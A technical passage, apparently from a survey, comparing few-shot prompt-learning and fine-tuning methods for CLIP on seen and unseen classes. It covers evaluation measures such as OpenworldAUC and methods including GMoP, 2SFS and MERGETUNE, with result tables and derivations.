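| CoOp's prompt averaged with the original prompt | 65.34 | 69.26 |
| DeCoOp | 66.54 | 69.69 |

Letting CLIP choose the group added 2.5 points to CoOp's overall accuracy and restored the accuracy that CoOp had lost on unseen classes. The trained detectors added another 1.7 points overall but lost 1.6 on unseen classes, so the gain came from the seen classes. The fourth row is a bigger challenge to DeCoOp because averaging the learned prompt with the original one, in the style of WiSE-FT, came within half a point of DeCoOp's overall accuracy without any detector.

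### Rankings when all classes compete

The same experiments show how far the harmonic mean of restricted accuracies, HM, predicts joint accuracy:

| Method | HM, ViT-B/16 | HM, ViT-B/32 | Joint, ViT-B/16 | Joint, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.84 | 67.13 | 63.92 | 60.36 |
| CLIP with several templates | 71.65 | 67.76 | 65.39 | 60.73 |
| CoOp | 72.14 | 67.86 | 65.57 | 61.03 |
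| SHIP | 72.26 | 69.25 | 64.51 | 59.91 |
| CoCoOp | 74.72 | 70.77 | 67.67 | 62.96 |
| DeCoOp | 76.13 | 72.51 | 69.69 | 65.75 |

DeCoOp and CoCoOp take the first two places on every measure. SHIP, which trains a generator to produce image features from class names, changes rank depending on the measure. With ViT-B/32 it is third by harmonic mean but last by joint accuracy, below even zero-shot CLIP. The most striking reversal is on EuroSAT, where SHIP beat DeCoOp by 5.4 points on the harmonic mean (77.74 against 72.35) but trailed it by 8.7 points on joint accuracy (50.23% against 58.93%).

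Apart from SHIP, the methods rank in the same order on both measures. The harmonic mean is therefore a fair guide to large differences between methods, but it can be very misleading for a method that confuses seen classes with unseen ones.

### What three common measures leave out

Hua and colleagues argue that a good measure for mixed classes should cover both detection and classification, and should stay the same when the ratio of seen to unseen images changes. They find that each of the usual measures fails to meet one of these requirements.

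The harmonic mean of restricted accuracies does not measure how well a model detects whether an image belongs to a seen or unseen class. Suppose two models both give a picture of a beagle a logit of 27 for "beagle", the highest among the seen breeds. The best unseen breed gets 25 in the first model and 28 in the second. Both models are correct in the restricted test, but in a joint test the second classifies the beagle as an unseen breed. The proof that two models can have the same harmonic mean but perform differently in practice uses this kind of change, which can be arbitrarily large. For example, adding 100 to every unseen logit preserves the order within each group, and therefore the harmonic mean, but the model then gets every seen image wrong in a joint test.

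Overall accuracy, the joint accuracy over all test images, does penalise such mistakes, but it depends on the mix of seen and unseen images. Hua and colleagues tested TCP, a prompt-learning method that adapts its prompts to each class, on the texture dataset DTD. The same model's overall accuracy was 40.94% with ten unseen images for every seen one, 54.61% with equal numbers and 67.74% with ten seen images for every unseen one. This dependence is a drawback for comparing methods when the future mix is unknown, but a user who knows the mix needs this figure.

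AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn seen image gets a higher detection score than a randomly drawn unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. It does not depend on the mix of seen and unseen images, but it measures only detection, not whether the model then names the right class. LoCoOp, which uses the backgrounds of training pictures as stand-ins for unfamiliar objects, has an average AUROC of 89.87%, compared with PromptSRC's 86.20%. Yet its harmonic mean is 71.44, about the same as zero-shot CLIP's and below PromptSRC's 78.83.

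The same objection exists in open-set recognition, where a model must reject images of unknown classes but need not name them. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) strongly discourages judging such systems by AUROC because it measures only detection.

AUROC results also conflict on whether prompt learning harms detection. Zhou and colleagues report that CoOp lowered CLIP's average AUROC from 80.67% to 75.81%, while Hua and colleagues report an increase from 79.62% to 84.27%. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, since both groups used ViT-B/16, 16 context vectors and the highest probability among the seen classes as the detection score. The increase fits better with Mai and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models can separate seen and unseen classes well once γ has removed the logit bias.

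Adding AUROC to the two restricted accuracies does not solve the problem either. Suppose the detector and the classifier each fail on one of two seen images. The model gets one image right if they fail on the same image, but neither if they fail on different images. The separate scores, and therefore any weighted sum of them, can be identical in both cases.

### How OpenworldAUC works

OpenworldAUC avoids this by requiring every step to succeed on the same images. Draw one seen image and one unseen image at random. The pair counts as a success if all of the following hold:

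- the classifier for seen classes, g, names the seen image correctly;
- the classifier for unseen classes, h, names the unseen image correctly;
- the detector, r, gives the seen image a higher score than the unseen one.

OpenworldAUC is the probability of success:

OpenworldAUC = P(g(x_s) = y_s and r(x_s) > r(x_u) and h(x_u) = y_u)

Here x_s and x_u are the seen and unseen images, and y_s and y_u are their true classes. Each pair contains one image from each group, so the ratio of seen to unseen images in the test set does not affect the expected score. In the DTD test, where overall accuracy varied by 27 points, TCP's OpenworldAUC stayed between 35.43% and 38.62%. *OpenAUC* (2022) had earlier combined detection and classification in pairs of images for open-set recognition, but did not cover naming unseen classes.

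OpenworldAUC is also the area under a curve traced by varying the detection threshold. One axis shows the share of seen images that the model either mistakes for unseen or assigns to the wrong class. The other shows the share of unseen images that it both detects as unseen and classifies correctly. If the detector is the logit gap and the same model classifies both groups, this area equals the AUSUC of Chao and colleagues, by an equivalence they noted. OpenworldAUC extends AUSUC to systems with a separate detector.

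An example with invented rates shows how the parts combine. Suppose that a model names 80% of seen images and 70% of unseen images correctly within their groups, and that its detector ranks 90% of pairs correctly. If ranking errors are independent of naming errors, then

OpenworldAUC = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.504

The result depends on the assumption that ranking errors and naming errors are independent. The model names both images correctly in 56% of pairs, since the two images are drawn separately. OpenworldAUC is 0.56 if all the ranking errors fall on pairs with a naming error, and 0.46 if they all fall on correctly named pairs.

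In real results, the errors tend to overlap a little. On Flowers102, for example, DePT has a seen accuracy of 97.68%, an unseen accuracy of 75.38% and an AUROC of 92.83%. The product of the three is 68.4%, slightly below the measured OpenworldAUC of 69.46%.

### GMoP trains a prompt for each job

Hua and colleagues also designed a method to raise this score, Gated Mixture-of-Prompts (GMoP). They argue that one prompt cannot serve detection and both kinds of classification well, because the tasks pull it in different directions. GMoP divides the work:

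1. A learned prompt of four vectors classifies the seen classes, trained with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. A fixed, hand-written prompt classifies the unseen classes, since any prompt trained on the seen classes would tend to overfit to them.
3. Three learned prompts of 16 vectors act as detectors. As in DeCoOp, each trains on a different division of the seen classes into simulated seen and simulated unseen groups. At test time the highest of their three scores counts.

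The detectors learn from pairs of images, one from each simulated group. The loss for a pair is

φ_s · (1 − (r(x_s) − r(x_u)))² · φ_u

The middle factor shrinks as the detector scores the simulated seen image further above the simulated unseen one. The factors φ_s and φ_u form the gate. Each lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the classifier's logit for the image's true class, so pairs that are classified correctly and confidently get more weight. This matches OpenworldAUC, which counts a correct ranking only if both images are also classified correctly. A further cross-entropy term keeps the detector's features from degrading.

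Removing the gate lowered average OpenworldAUC over the eleven datasets only slightly, from 60.94% to 60.29%. Using a single prompt for all the jobs did much worse on the datasets where Hua and colleagues tried it.

The theoretical upper limit on GMoP's error includes the error of the hand-written prompt on the unseen classes, which training does not change, and a term for the difference between simulated and real unseen classes. More training images and more divisions reduce only the other terms.

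### Results on fifteen benchmarks

Hua and colleagues re-ran ten competing methods on the eleven-dataset suite and on four of the five ImageNet variants from the WiSE-FT tests (all but ObjectNet). For the variants, the models trained on half of ImageNet's classes and faced all the classes of the variant. The first three columns here are averages over the eleven datasets, and the last is the average of the four variants:

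| Method | HM | AUROC | OpenworldAUC | OpenworldAUC, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.55 | 79.62 | 47.83 | 35.7 |
| CoOp | 70.65 | 84.27 | 47.59 | 35.6 |
| Gallop | 77.75 | 85.81 | 56.90 | 35.1 |
| PromptSRC | 78.83 | 86.20 | 58.21 | 38.2 |
| DeCoOp | 76.10 | 90.68 | 58.77 | 38.5 |
| DePT | 78.37 | 87.37 | 59.00 | 38.2 |
| GMoP | 78.24 | 91.08 | 60.94 | 39.7 |

GMoP had the highest average OpenworldAUC in both collections and came first on each of the four variants. It also led on average when Hua and colleagues made one group of test images five times as large as the other. Its lead was small when they mixed the 500 ImageNet training classes with the classes of seven other datasets, 43.65% to DeCoOp's 43.21%.

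Each of GMoP's main rivals has a different weakness. DePT, tested here in its KgCoOp version, classifies well but is poor at telling seen from unseen classes on some datasets. On EuroSAT its AUROC is 68.33%, while MaPLe reaches 86.04%. Gallop, which learns from parts of each image as well as the whole, is very accurate on seen classes but weak on unseen ones. On ImageNet it scores 79.25% on seen classes, the best of the four methods compared in detail, but 64.02% on unseen classes, against 70.46% for GMoP. DeCoOp separates seen from unseen classes almost as well as GMoP but classifies less accurately, with the lowest harmonic mean of the four.

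GMoP does not lead on every dataset. MaPLe and TCP beat it on EuroSAT, TCP also beats it on UCF101 (human actions), and DePT beats it on FGVCAircraft, where no method exceeds 13%. It leads DePT by 0.07 points on each of Caltech101 and StanfordCars, less than the variation between runs. It ranks fourth on harmonic mean, behind PromptSRC, TCP and DePT.

Most of GMoP's remaining loss in OpenworldAUC comes from choosing the wrong class within the right group, which suggests that further gains would have to come from better classification within each group. On Flowers102, GMoP correctly classifies 96.53% of seen and 77.16% of unseen images within their groups, so even a perfect detector could not raise OpenworldAUC above about 74.5%. The actual score is 72.79%. On ImageNet, the maximum is about 53.6% and the score is 52.64%. Detection errors therefore lower GMoP's score by less than two points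 on either dataset.

### One threshold in use

OpenworldAUC covers every possible threshold, but a deployed model must use one. The invented model described earlier names 80% of seen and 70% of unseen images correctly. Suppose it has a perfect detector that scores all seen images above 0.62 and all unseen images between 0.50 and 0.60. Its OpenworldAUC is then 0.56, the highest possible with those two accuracies. If the test has equal numbers of seen and unseen images, a threshold of 0.61 gives an overall accuracy of 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, the model treats every image as seen, and its overall accuracy is 40%.

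Hua and colleagues prove that, at any threshold, the share of seen images the model gets wrong multiplied by the share of unseen images it gets wrong cannot exceed 1 − OpenworldAUC. This guarantee is weak. At GMoP's average score of 0.61, the product can be as high as 0.39, so the guarantee would allow a model to get 30% of seen images and all unseen images wrong.

The problem affects AUROC too. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show that detectors with equal AUROC can differ widely in how sensitive they are to the threshold. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images, one detector trained on CIFAR10's ten kinds of object missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images from one dataset and 50.9% of those from SVHN, although its AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%. They recommend also reporting results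 at one fixed threshold, chosen without the test data.

Researchers in open-set recognition disagree about whether choosing a threshold on validation data is practical. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports accuracy at a single threshold chosen this way, alongside measures that cover all thresholds. *SmoothOperator* (2026) does not use this accuracy because choosing the threshold requires a substitute set of unknown images, often from another dataset. Its own fixed-threshold measure allows 5% of unknown images to be classified as known.

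A camera-trap owner has the same difficulty. Simulating unseen classes is one way to address it, and DeCoOp's joint accuracy of 69.69% already reflects any accuracy lost by estimating its threshold. Hua and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for GMoP at a fixed threshold. The loss from estimation can be large. When Mai and colleagues estimated γ from simulated unseen classes on VTAB, overall accuracy was 12 points lower than with the best γ.

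## Two-stage fine-tuning (2SFS): when training on seen classes starts to hurt unseen ones

DeCoOp and GMoP protect accuracy on unseen classes by giving those classes a separate classifier. Another option is to stop training the encoders before that accuracy starts to fall. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy during training and found that it usually rises on both seen and unseen classes at first, then keeps rising on seen classes while falling on unseen ones. Their method, Two-Stage Few-Shot Adaptation (2SFS), trains the encoders only during the early period and uses the remaining steps to train a classifier for the seen classes.

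### Training a small part of the model

Sixteen images per class are few for a model with about 150 million weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning therefore trains a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. Prompt learning is one form of it, and these are others:

- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W, so that the layer computes Wx + s·BAx, where s is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged before training. At rank 2, a matrix of 768 × 768 weights needs only 3,072 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.
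- **Adapters** are small trainable modules attached to frozen layers.
- **BitFit** trains only the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs.
- **LayerNorm tuning** trains only the normalisation layers, which standardise a layer's values, multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift.

Training fewer parameters is not always better. In *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning* (2024), fine-tuning the whole image encoder on a few images per class beat earlier methods by more than three points. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) attributes poor results from full fine-tuning to the Adam optimiser.

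Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced CLIP-LoRA, which applies rank-2 LoRA to three of the attention matrices in every layer of both encoders. It trains with plain cross-entropy and the same settings on every dataset. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, training takes 50 minutes, compared with two hours for CoOp. Their main experiments had training images for every class. *GLAD* (2025) criticises this narrow testing, which left open how well LoRA generalises.

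*MMA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attaches adapters only to the upper layers. The researchers trained classifiers to identify an example's dataset from each layer's features. The classifiers were more accurate on upper layers, so the researchers concluded that these layers hold dataset-specific knowledge and that the lower ones should be left unchanged. Each Multi-Modal Adapter compresses its input to 32 numbers, passes them through a small layer that both encoders share, and expands the result. MMA multiplies this output by 0.001 before adding it to the frozen layer's output.

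Raising that multiplier from 0.0001 to 0.001 improved both seen accuracy (79.40% to 83.20%) and unseen accuracy (75.57% to 76.80%). At 0.01, seen accuracy rose further, to 84.27%, but unseen accuracy fell to 74.32%.

### Where the curves part

Farina and colleagues found a similar pattern over the course of training. They trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 images per seen class from DTD (textures) and FGVCAircraft, using LoRA, BitFit or LayerNorm tuning. Each run lasted 8,000 steps, the same as CLIP-LoRA's training. They measured accuracy on held-out images from the seen and unseen halves of the classes.

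Accuracy on seen and unseen classes rose together until a point that Farina and colleagues call the breakpoint. After it, seen accuracy kept rising while unseen accuracy fell and did not recover. None of the three techniques has a component designed to protect unseen classes, so the early gain on those classes came from ordinary training on the seen ones. Farina and colleagues distinguish the later decline from ordinary overfitting because the model still improved on new images of the seen classes, having specialised in those classes rather than memorised the training images.

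LayerNorm tuning reached the breakpoint far later than LoRA or BitFit and lost less accuracy on unseen classes afterwards, but it separated the seen classes less well than LoRA. It also trains the fewest parameters, about 61,000, compared with 125,000 for BitFit and 184,000 for LoRA.

Farina and colleagues found that the breaks also varied by dataset and were sharpest on EuroSAT. With LayerNorm tuning on ImageNet and SUN397, which have many more classes and therefore more training images, unseen accuracy levelled off without a break. On Food101 and Pets, seen accuracy stalled or declined at about the same time as unseen accuracy, so longer training helped neither group.

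Other evidence on the components is mixed. Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis (2024), in *Quantified Task Misalignment to Inform PEFT*, fine-tuned CLIP on cars, traffic signs or house numbers and tested it on other datasets. BitFit caused the most forgetting, and LoRA caused hardly any. But the model also learned the new tasks least well with LoRA, so it may not have trained far enough to forget much.

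In the VTAB experiments of Mai and colleagues, fine-tuned models were usually better than the original at telling unseen classes apart. Their training may have ended before any breakpoint, because they used a different optimiser from Farina and colleagues and a learning rate one-twentieth as large.

### Two stages with one switch

2SFS sets the number of training steps at 300 times the number of images per class, so it trains for 4,800 steps with 16 images per class. Each step uses 32 images.

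1. For the first 60% of the steps (2,880), 2SFS trains the LayerNorm scales and shifts in both encoders, with cross-entropy over the seen classes.
2. It then freezes both encoders and stores the text embedding of each seen class as that class's weight vector.
3. For the remaining 1,920 steps, it trains only these vectors, again on the seen classes.
4. At test time, a seen class uses its trained vector. An unseen class uses the text embedding of its name, computed with the text encoder from the end of the first stage.

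The second stage raises accuracy on seen classes without changing the image embeddings or the weights of unseen classes. Restricted accuracy on unseen classes therefore depends entirely on the first stage, and 2SFS protects it only by stopping that stage early.

The second stage's effect on accuracy varies widely by dataset. When Farina and colleagues trained on all classes, the second stage added 11.2 points of accuracy on FGVCAircraft and 10.6 on StanfordCars, compared with stopping after the first stage. It added only 0.2 on EuroSAT and lowered accuracy by 0.4 on Pets and 1.4 on Food101, where the first stage had probably run too long.

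The two-stage design also works with other techniques. Using LoRA in the first stage and switching to the second after 30% of the steps gave an unseen accuracy of 73.65%, against 70.63% for CLIP-LoRA, and seen accuracy rose slightly. Using CoOp's prompts in the first stage raised unseen accuracy from 63.22% to 68.27%. Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar 69.68% by training CoOp for only ten epochs, which again suggests that the gain comes from early stopping.

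### How the switch was chosen

Farina and colleagues chose the switch point on ImageNet alone, trying values from 20% to 80% of the budget, and applied the best one to every other dataset and model size. The choice made little difference on ImageNet, where the harmonic mean stayed within about a point of its best value. The total budget also mattered little. With 100, 300 and 500 steps per image, the harmonic mean was 73.86, 74.20 and 74.12, respectively.

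ImageNet is a poor guide to the other datasets, however, because it is one of the two on which LayerNorm tuning showed no break, so a late switch can be harmless there. Switching late can do harm on a dataset like EuroSAT, whose 80 training images get as many steps as ImageNet's 8,000. 2SFS scored 67.09% on EuroSAT's unseen classes, while MMA reached 82.34%.

Farina and colleagues suspected that the first stage had gone past the breakpoint. To test this, they used one image per step instead of 32, which raised the harmonic mean on EuroSAT from 79.29 to 84.32. Their results with fewer labelled images also support this explanation. With eight images per class, the first stage lasts half as long, and unseen accuracy on EuroSAT was 75.09%. Doubling the number of images lowered unseen accuracy by eight points, probably because it also doubled the length of training.

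### Results in two tests

This table gives averages over the eleven datasets with ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class. The first three columns come from the usual half-and-half test. The last gives accuracy when every class has training images:

| Method | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean | All classes trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | 65.1 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 | 80.0 |
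| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.60 | 77.00 | 77.3 |
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 | 78.6 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 85.32 | 70.63 | 77.28 | 83.0 |
| MMA | 83.20 | 76.80 | 79.87 | 81.0 |
| 2SFS, LayerNorm | 85.55 | 75.48 | 80.20 | 82.9 |
| 2SFS, LoRA | 85.97 | 73.65 | 79.33 | 83.6 |

Methods that lead in one test fall behind in the other. CLIP-LoRA was the best earlier method when all classes had training images, but its unseen accuracy was 3.6 points below zero-shot CLIP's. MMA had the best harmonic mean of the earlier methods but trailed CLIP-LoRA by two points in the all-class test. KgCoOp and MaPLe clearly beat CoOp on the harmonic mean but lost to it in the all-class test. Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model protects accuracy on unseen classes, but it lowers accuracy when every class has training images.

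Some of this reversal comes from training settings rather than the methods. Zanella and Ben Ayed ran MaPLe with the very short training procedure designed for the test with unseen classes. A longer schedule might have raised its accuracy when it was trained on all classes.

2SFS came close to the best result in both tests with the same settings. With all classes trained, its LayerNorm version was 0.1 points behind CLIP-LoRA on ViT-B/16, and 0.3 and 0.2 points ahead on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. This consistency is better evidence for the method than its lead of only 0.33 points over MMA on the harmonic mean. Farina and colleagues report that 2SFS has the highest harmonic mean on eight of eleven datasets. The correct count is seven, because MMA's published harmonic mean for UCF101 is lower than the one calculated from its accuracies on seen and unseen classes.

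The comparison also omits PromptSRC, whose harmonic mean is 79.97, and CLIP-CITE, which matches 2SFS on seen classes and is 1.6 points better on unseen ones. Farina and colleagues average three runs. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026), which uses 2SFS as a baseline, repeats each experiment on ten different samples of training images and reports the spread, which is a better way to judge such small differences.

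EuroSAT accounts for nearly all of MMA's advantage on unseen classes. On the other ten datasets, MMA averages 76.4% and 2SFS averages 76.3%. The drop on EuroSAT is larger with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, where 2SFS lowered unseen accuracy from 82.90% to 64.69%. This was enough to put its average over all datasets slightly below zero-shot CLIP's.

With four images per class, 2SFS widened its lead over MMA, scoring 78.88 against 74.90. Farina and colleagues suggest that 2SFS copes better with little data because it trains about a tenth as many parameters. The training schedules may explain more of the gap. MMA trains for five passes through the data, which is at most ten steps on EuroSAT's 20 images. Its accuracy on EuroSAT's seen classes was 50.13%, below zero-shot CLIP's 56.48%, while 2SFS, which trained for 1,200 steps, reached 91.29%.

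### Two kinds of weights in one label set

Farina and colleagues score images of seen and unseen classes separately, so their results do not show how 2SFS would perform with both groups in one label set. 2SFS uses vectors trained on images to classify seen classes and text embeddings to classify unseen ones. The training loss never compares the two kinds, so their logits may not be comparable.

Suppose a photo of a Bengal cat, an unseen breed, has a cosine similarity of 0.26 to the text embedding for Bengal and 0.25 to the one for Abyssinian, a seen breed (these numbers are invented). The second stage moves the Abyssinian vector towards photos of Abyssinians. Because Bengals look similar, the Bengal photo's similarity to that vector may also rise, say to 0.27, and the photo would then be labelled Abyssinian. Restricted accuracy on unseen classes would not include this error, because Abyssinian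 is not a candidate label in that test. A calibration factor could offset such a logit bias, but the size of the bias in 2SFS is unknown.

The other difficulty is choosing when to switch stages, because the breakpoint is visible only in unseen accuracy, which a user without images of the unseen classes cannot measure. Even the ImageNet setting came from a search that used labelled images of ImageNet's unseen half. Farina and colleagues chose not to tune the switch for each dataset, since a real user has no labelled images to spare, and they list a stopping rule that needs no validation data as future work. Reliance on tuning is common in this field. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* found that leading methods beat a simple linear classifier only with settings tuned on each target task.

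A user could adapt pseudo cross-validation to choose when to switch stages, by holding out some of the seen classes during a trial run and noting when accuracy on them starts to fall. As with γ, the estimate would be least reliable on datasets with few classes, such as EuroSAT, where the timing of the switch matters most.

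## MERGETUNE and Decoupled Mode Connectivity: merging after fine-tuning

2SFS stops training the encoders before accuracy on unseen classes falls. Two methods from 2026 instead start with a model that has already been fine-tuned and train it further to recover abilities that CLIP lost. MERGETUNE trains one model that combines the fine-tuned model with the original. Marouf and colleagues' Decoupled Mode Connectivity (DMC) trains two prompts and mixes them. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are restricted accuracies on the eleven-dataset suite, with ViT-B/16 and 16 images per seen class.

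### Low loss along a straight line

Averaging the weights of two models, as WiSE-FT does, helps only if the models between them are also accurate. This property is known as linear mode connectivity. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) measures it with the error barrier:

barrier = (highest error on the straight line between two models) − (average error of the two models)

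Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero, allowing up to two percentage points for noise. For example, if two models misclassify 20% and 22% of images and their worst mixture misclassifies 22.5%, the barrier is 1.5 points and the models are connected. If the worst mixture misclassifies 60%, the barrier is 39 points and they are not.

This definition assumes that both models perform the same task. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, extended the idea to networks that learn one task after another. They trained a network on a first task, then continued training on either the second task alone or both tasks together. Training on the second task alone made the network forget the first. The first-task loss stayed low along the straight line from the first-task network to the one trained on both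 tasks, but rose along the line to the one trained on the second task alone. A low-loss line existed only when the networks shared a starting point.

They turned this observation into a training objective. Let w₁ and w₂ be models trained on tasks 1 and 2, with losses L₁ and L₂. The merged model w should minimise the average, over α from 0 to 1, of

L₁(w₁ + α(w − w₁)) + L₂(w₂ + α(w − w₂))

The first term keeps the models on the line from w₁ to w good at task 1, and the second keeps those on the line from w₂ to w good at task 2.

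### Deriving MERGETUNE's loss

Wang and colleagues apply this objective to CLIP. The zero-shot model is w₁, the fine-tuned model is w₂, and L₂ is cross-entropy on the seen classes. In prompt learning, w stands for the class embeddings that the text encoder computes from the prompt.

L₁ would have to be CLIP's pretraining loss, which requires OpenAI's unreleased training data. Wang and colleagues replace it with a second-order expansion around w₁. Writing d for w − w₁,

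L₁(w₁ + αd) ≈ L₁(w₁) + α · gᵀd + (α²/2) · dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of L₁ at w₁, and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two assumptions simplify the expression:

1. The gradient g is about zero, because pretraining left CLIP near a minimum of L₁.
2. The matrix H is about μ times the identity matrix, so the loss curves equally in every direction.

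The middle term then disappears and the last becomes (μα²/2)‖w − w₁‖². Since α² averages 1/3 between 0 and 1, the whole first path reduces to a constant plus (μ/6)‖w − w₁‖². MERGETUNE absorbs μ/6 into a weight λ and minimises

L(w) = L₂(w) + λ‖w − w₁‖² + β · (average over α of L₂(w₂ + α(w − w₂)))

The first term is the loss of the deployed model, at the α = 1 end of the second path. Wang and colleagues give it full weight outside the average. When they kept it inside the average with weight β, the harmonic mean fell from 77.62 to 76.78 in runs that started from KgCoOp. Five evenly spaced values of α approximate the average well enough, though training then takes about three times as long as it does for KgCoOp.

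Both assumptions are doubtful. Pretraining minimised the loss over the encoders' weights, but no training adjusted the hand-written prompt that produces w₁. As for equal curvature, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a network trained on rotated handwritten digits had much higher curvature in a few directions than in the rest. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 0.1 in the first raises the loss by 0.5, while moving 0.5 in the second raises it by only 0.125. In their experiments, the network that forgot the first task ended closer to the first-task weights than the network that remembered it, so distance was a poor guide to forgetting.

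The penalty is better justified in practice, because KgCoOp already uses it on class embeddings. Wang and colleagues note that with β = 0, MERGETUNE's loss for prompts reduces to KgCoOp's. The new element is therefore the path back to the fine-tuned model.

### MERGETUNE's results and the baselines

MERGETUNE raised CoOp's harmonic mean from 71.66 to 77.24. Seen accuracy fell from 82.69% to 80.82%, and unseen accuracy rose from 63.22% to 73.97%, just below zero-shot CLIP's 74.22%. The harmonic mean also rose for three stronger methods:

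| Starting method | No merging | TIES | DARE | MERGETUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.66 | 66.32 | 70.59 | 77.24 |
| KgCoOp | 77.01 | 72.56 | 75.17 | 77.98 |
| MMA | 79.87 | 69.41 | 71.81 | 80.44 |
| PromptKD | 83.73 | 79.52 | 82.13 | 84.09 |

TIES and DARE merge models without further training. TIES discards the smallest weight changes from fine-tuning, and DARE discards a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest. Both lowered the harmonic mean in every case. With CoOp, they raised unseen accuracy by two to three points but lowered seen accuracy by 15.7 points (TIES) and 6.8 points (DARE).

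These failures do not rule out all training-free merging. In the DeCoOp experiments, averaging CoOp's prompt with the original one raised joint accuracy over all classes. Wang and colleagues did not include plain averaging in their tests on unseen classes, but Marouf and colleagues tested mixtures of zero-shot and CoOp class embeddings on Flowers102. The harmonic mean stayed below about 80 at every mixing ratio, while DMC reached about 84.

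The gain of 5.58 points over CoOp also exaggerates the benefit of merging. With one round of training, KgCoOp reaches almost the same harmonic mean as CoOp followed by MERGETUNE. The CoOp figures also come from the 2022 paper, and later runs of CoOp do better. When Marouf and colleagues trained CoOp again on four datasets, its harmonic mean averaged 79.52, compared with 76.15 for the 2022 figures. MERGETUNE reached 81.48 in the same experiment, a gain of about two points over the new CoOp runs and more than five over the old ones.

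An ablation by Wang and colleagues, starting from KgCoOp, separates the two penalties:

| Loss | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path to the fine-tuned model (β = 0) | 80.73 | 73.61 | 77.01 |
| No distance to zero-shot CLIP (λ = 0) | 83.39 | 61.86 | 71.03 |
| Both | 82.11 | 73.60 | 77.62 |

The distance penalty protects accuracy on unseen classes. The path raised seen accuracy by 1.38 points and left unseen accuracy unchanged. However, the first row repeats KgCoOp's published figures, so some of the difference may come from comparing separate runs.

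MERGETUNE also helped when the label set changed completely. After training on ImageNet, CoOp averaged 63.88% accuracy on the other ten datasets. Adding MERGETUNE raised this to 65.80%, compared with 65.24% for zero-shot CLIP. Starting from MMA, MERGETUNE beat zero-shot CLIP on nine of the ten datasets but remained two points behind on EuroSAT.

The method works for full fine-tuning too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on the five variants from the WiSE-FT tests. Average accuracy on the variants was 53.70% after fine-tuning, 60.64% after plain weight averaging and 62.29% after MERGETUNE. Averaging MERGETUNE's model with the original raised accuracy to 62.90%.

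MERGETUNE's gains were smaller with stronger pretrained models. It raised CoOp's harmonic mean by 1.93 points on CLIP's ViT-L/14 version and by 1.60 and 1.30 on two sizes of SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model. On the smaller SigLIP 2 model, accuracy did not decline on any dataset as training increased from 10 to 100 epochs.

### Opposed gradients in a single prompt

Marouf and colleagues argue that MERGETUNE is limited by asking one prompt to satisfy two losses. Cross-entropy pulls the class embeddings away from their zero-shot positions, and the distance penalty, which they write as R, pulls them back. If training has converged on the sum of the two, the total gradient is zero:

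∇L_CE + λ∇R = 0, so ∇L_CE = −λ∇R

The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, so no small change to the prompt can lower both losses. A different λ gives a different compromise. In the sweep by Wang and colleagues, with β at 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 20 lowered seen accuracy from 82.86% to 79.93% and raised unseen accuracy from 70.94% to 74.27%.

Marouf and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients in finished MERGETUNE prompts, on four datasets and from two starting methods. A cosine of −1 means that the gradients are exactly opposed:

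| Dataset | From CoOp | From KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

All eight values are negative, but this is weak evidence that a single prompt is the problem. The equation above gives −1 for any model that has converged on a sum of two competing losses, including one that no method could improve. Values between −1 and 0 reflect incomplete convergence and MERGETUNE's third term. The strength of the conflict was also almost uncorrelated with how much DMC helped (−0.05 across the eight cases).

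Marouf and colleagues illustrate their idea with a model that has one parameter, θ, and two quadratic losses:

L₁(θ) = (θ − a)² and L₂(θ) = (θ − b)²

L₁ stands for specialising in the seen classes and L₂ for staying general. Setting the derivative of (1 − λ)L₁ + λL₂ to zero gives θ = (1 − λ)a + λb. With a = 0 and b = 1, λ = 0.5 gives θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 on each objective, while λ = 0.8 gives θ = 0.8, with L₁ = 0.64 and L₂ = 0.04. Neither loss reaches zero for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

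With a separate parameter for each loss, training finds θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, and both losses are zero. But an image needs a single prediction, so the user must mix the two parameters:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₂ + αθ₁

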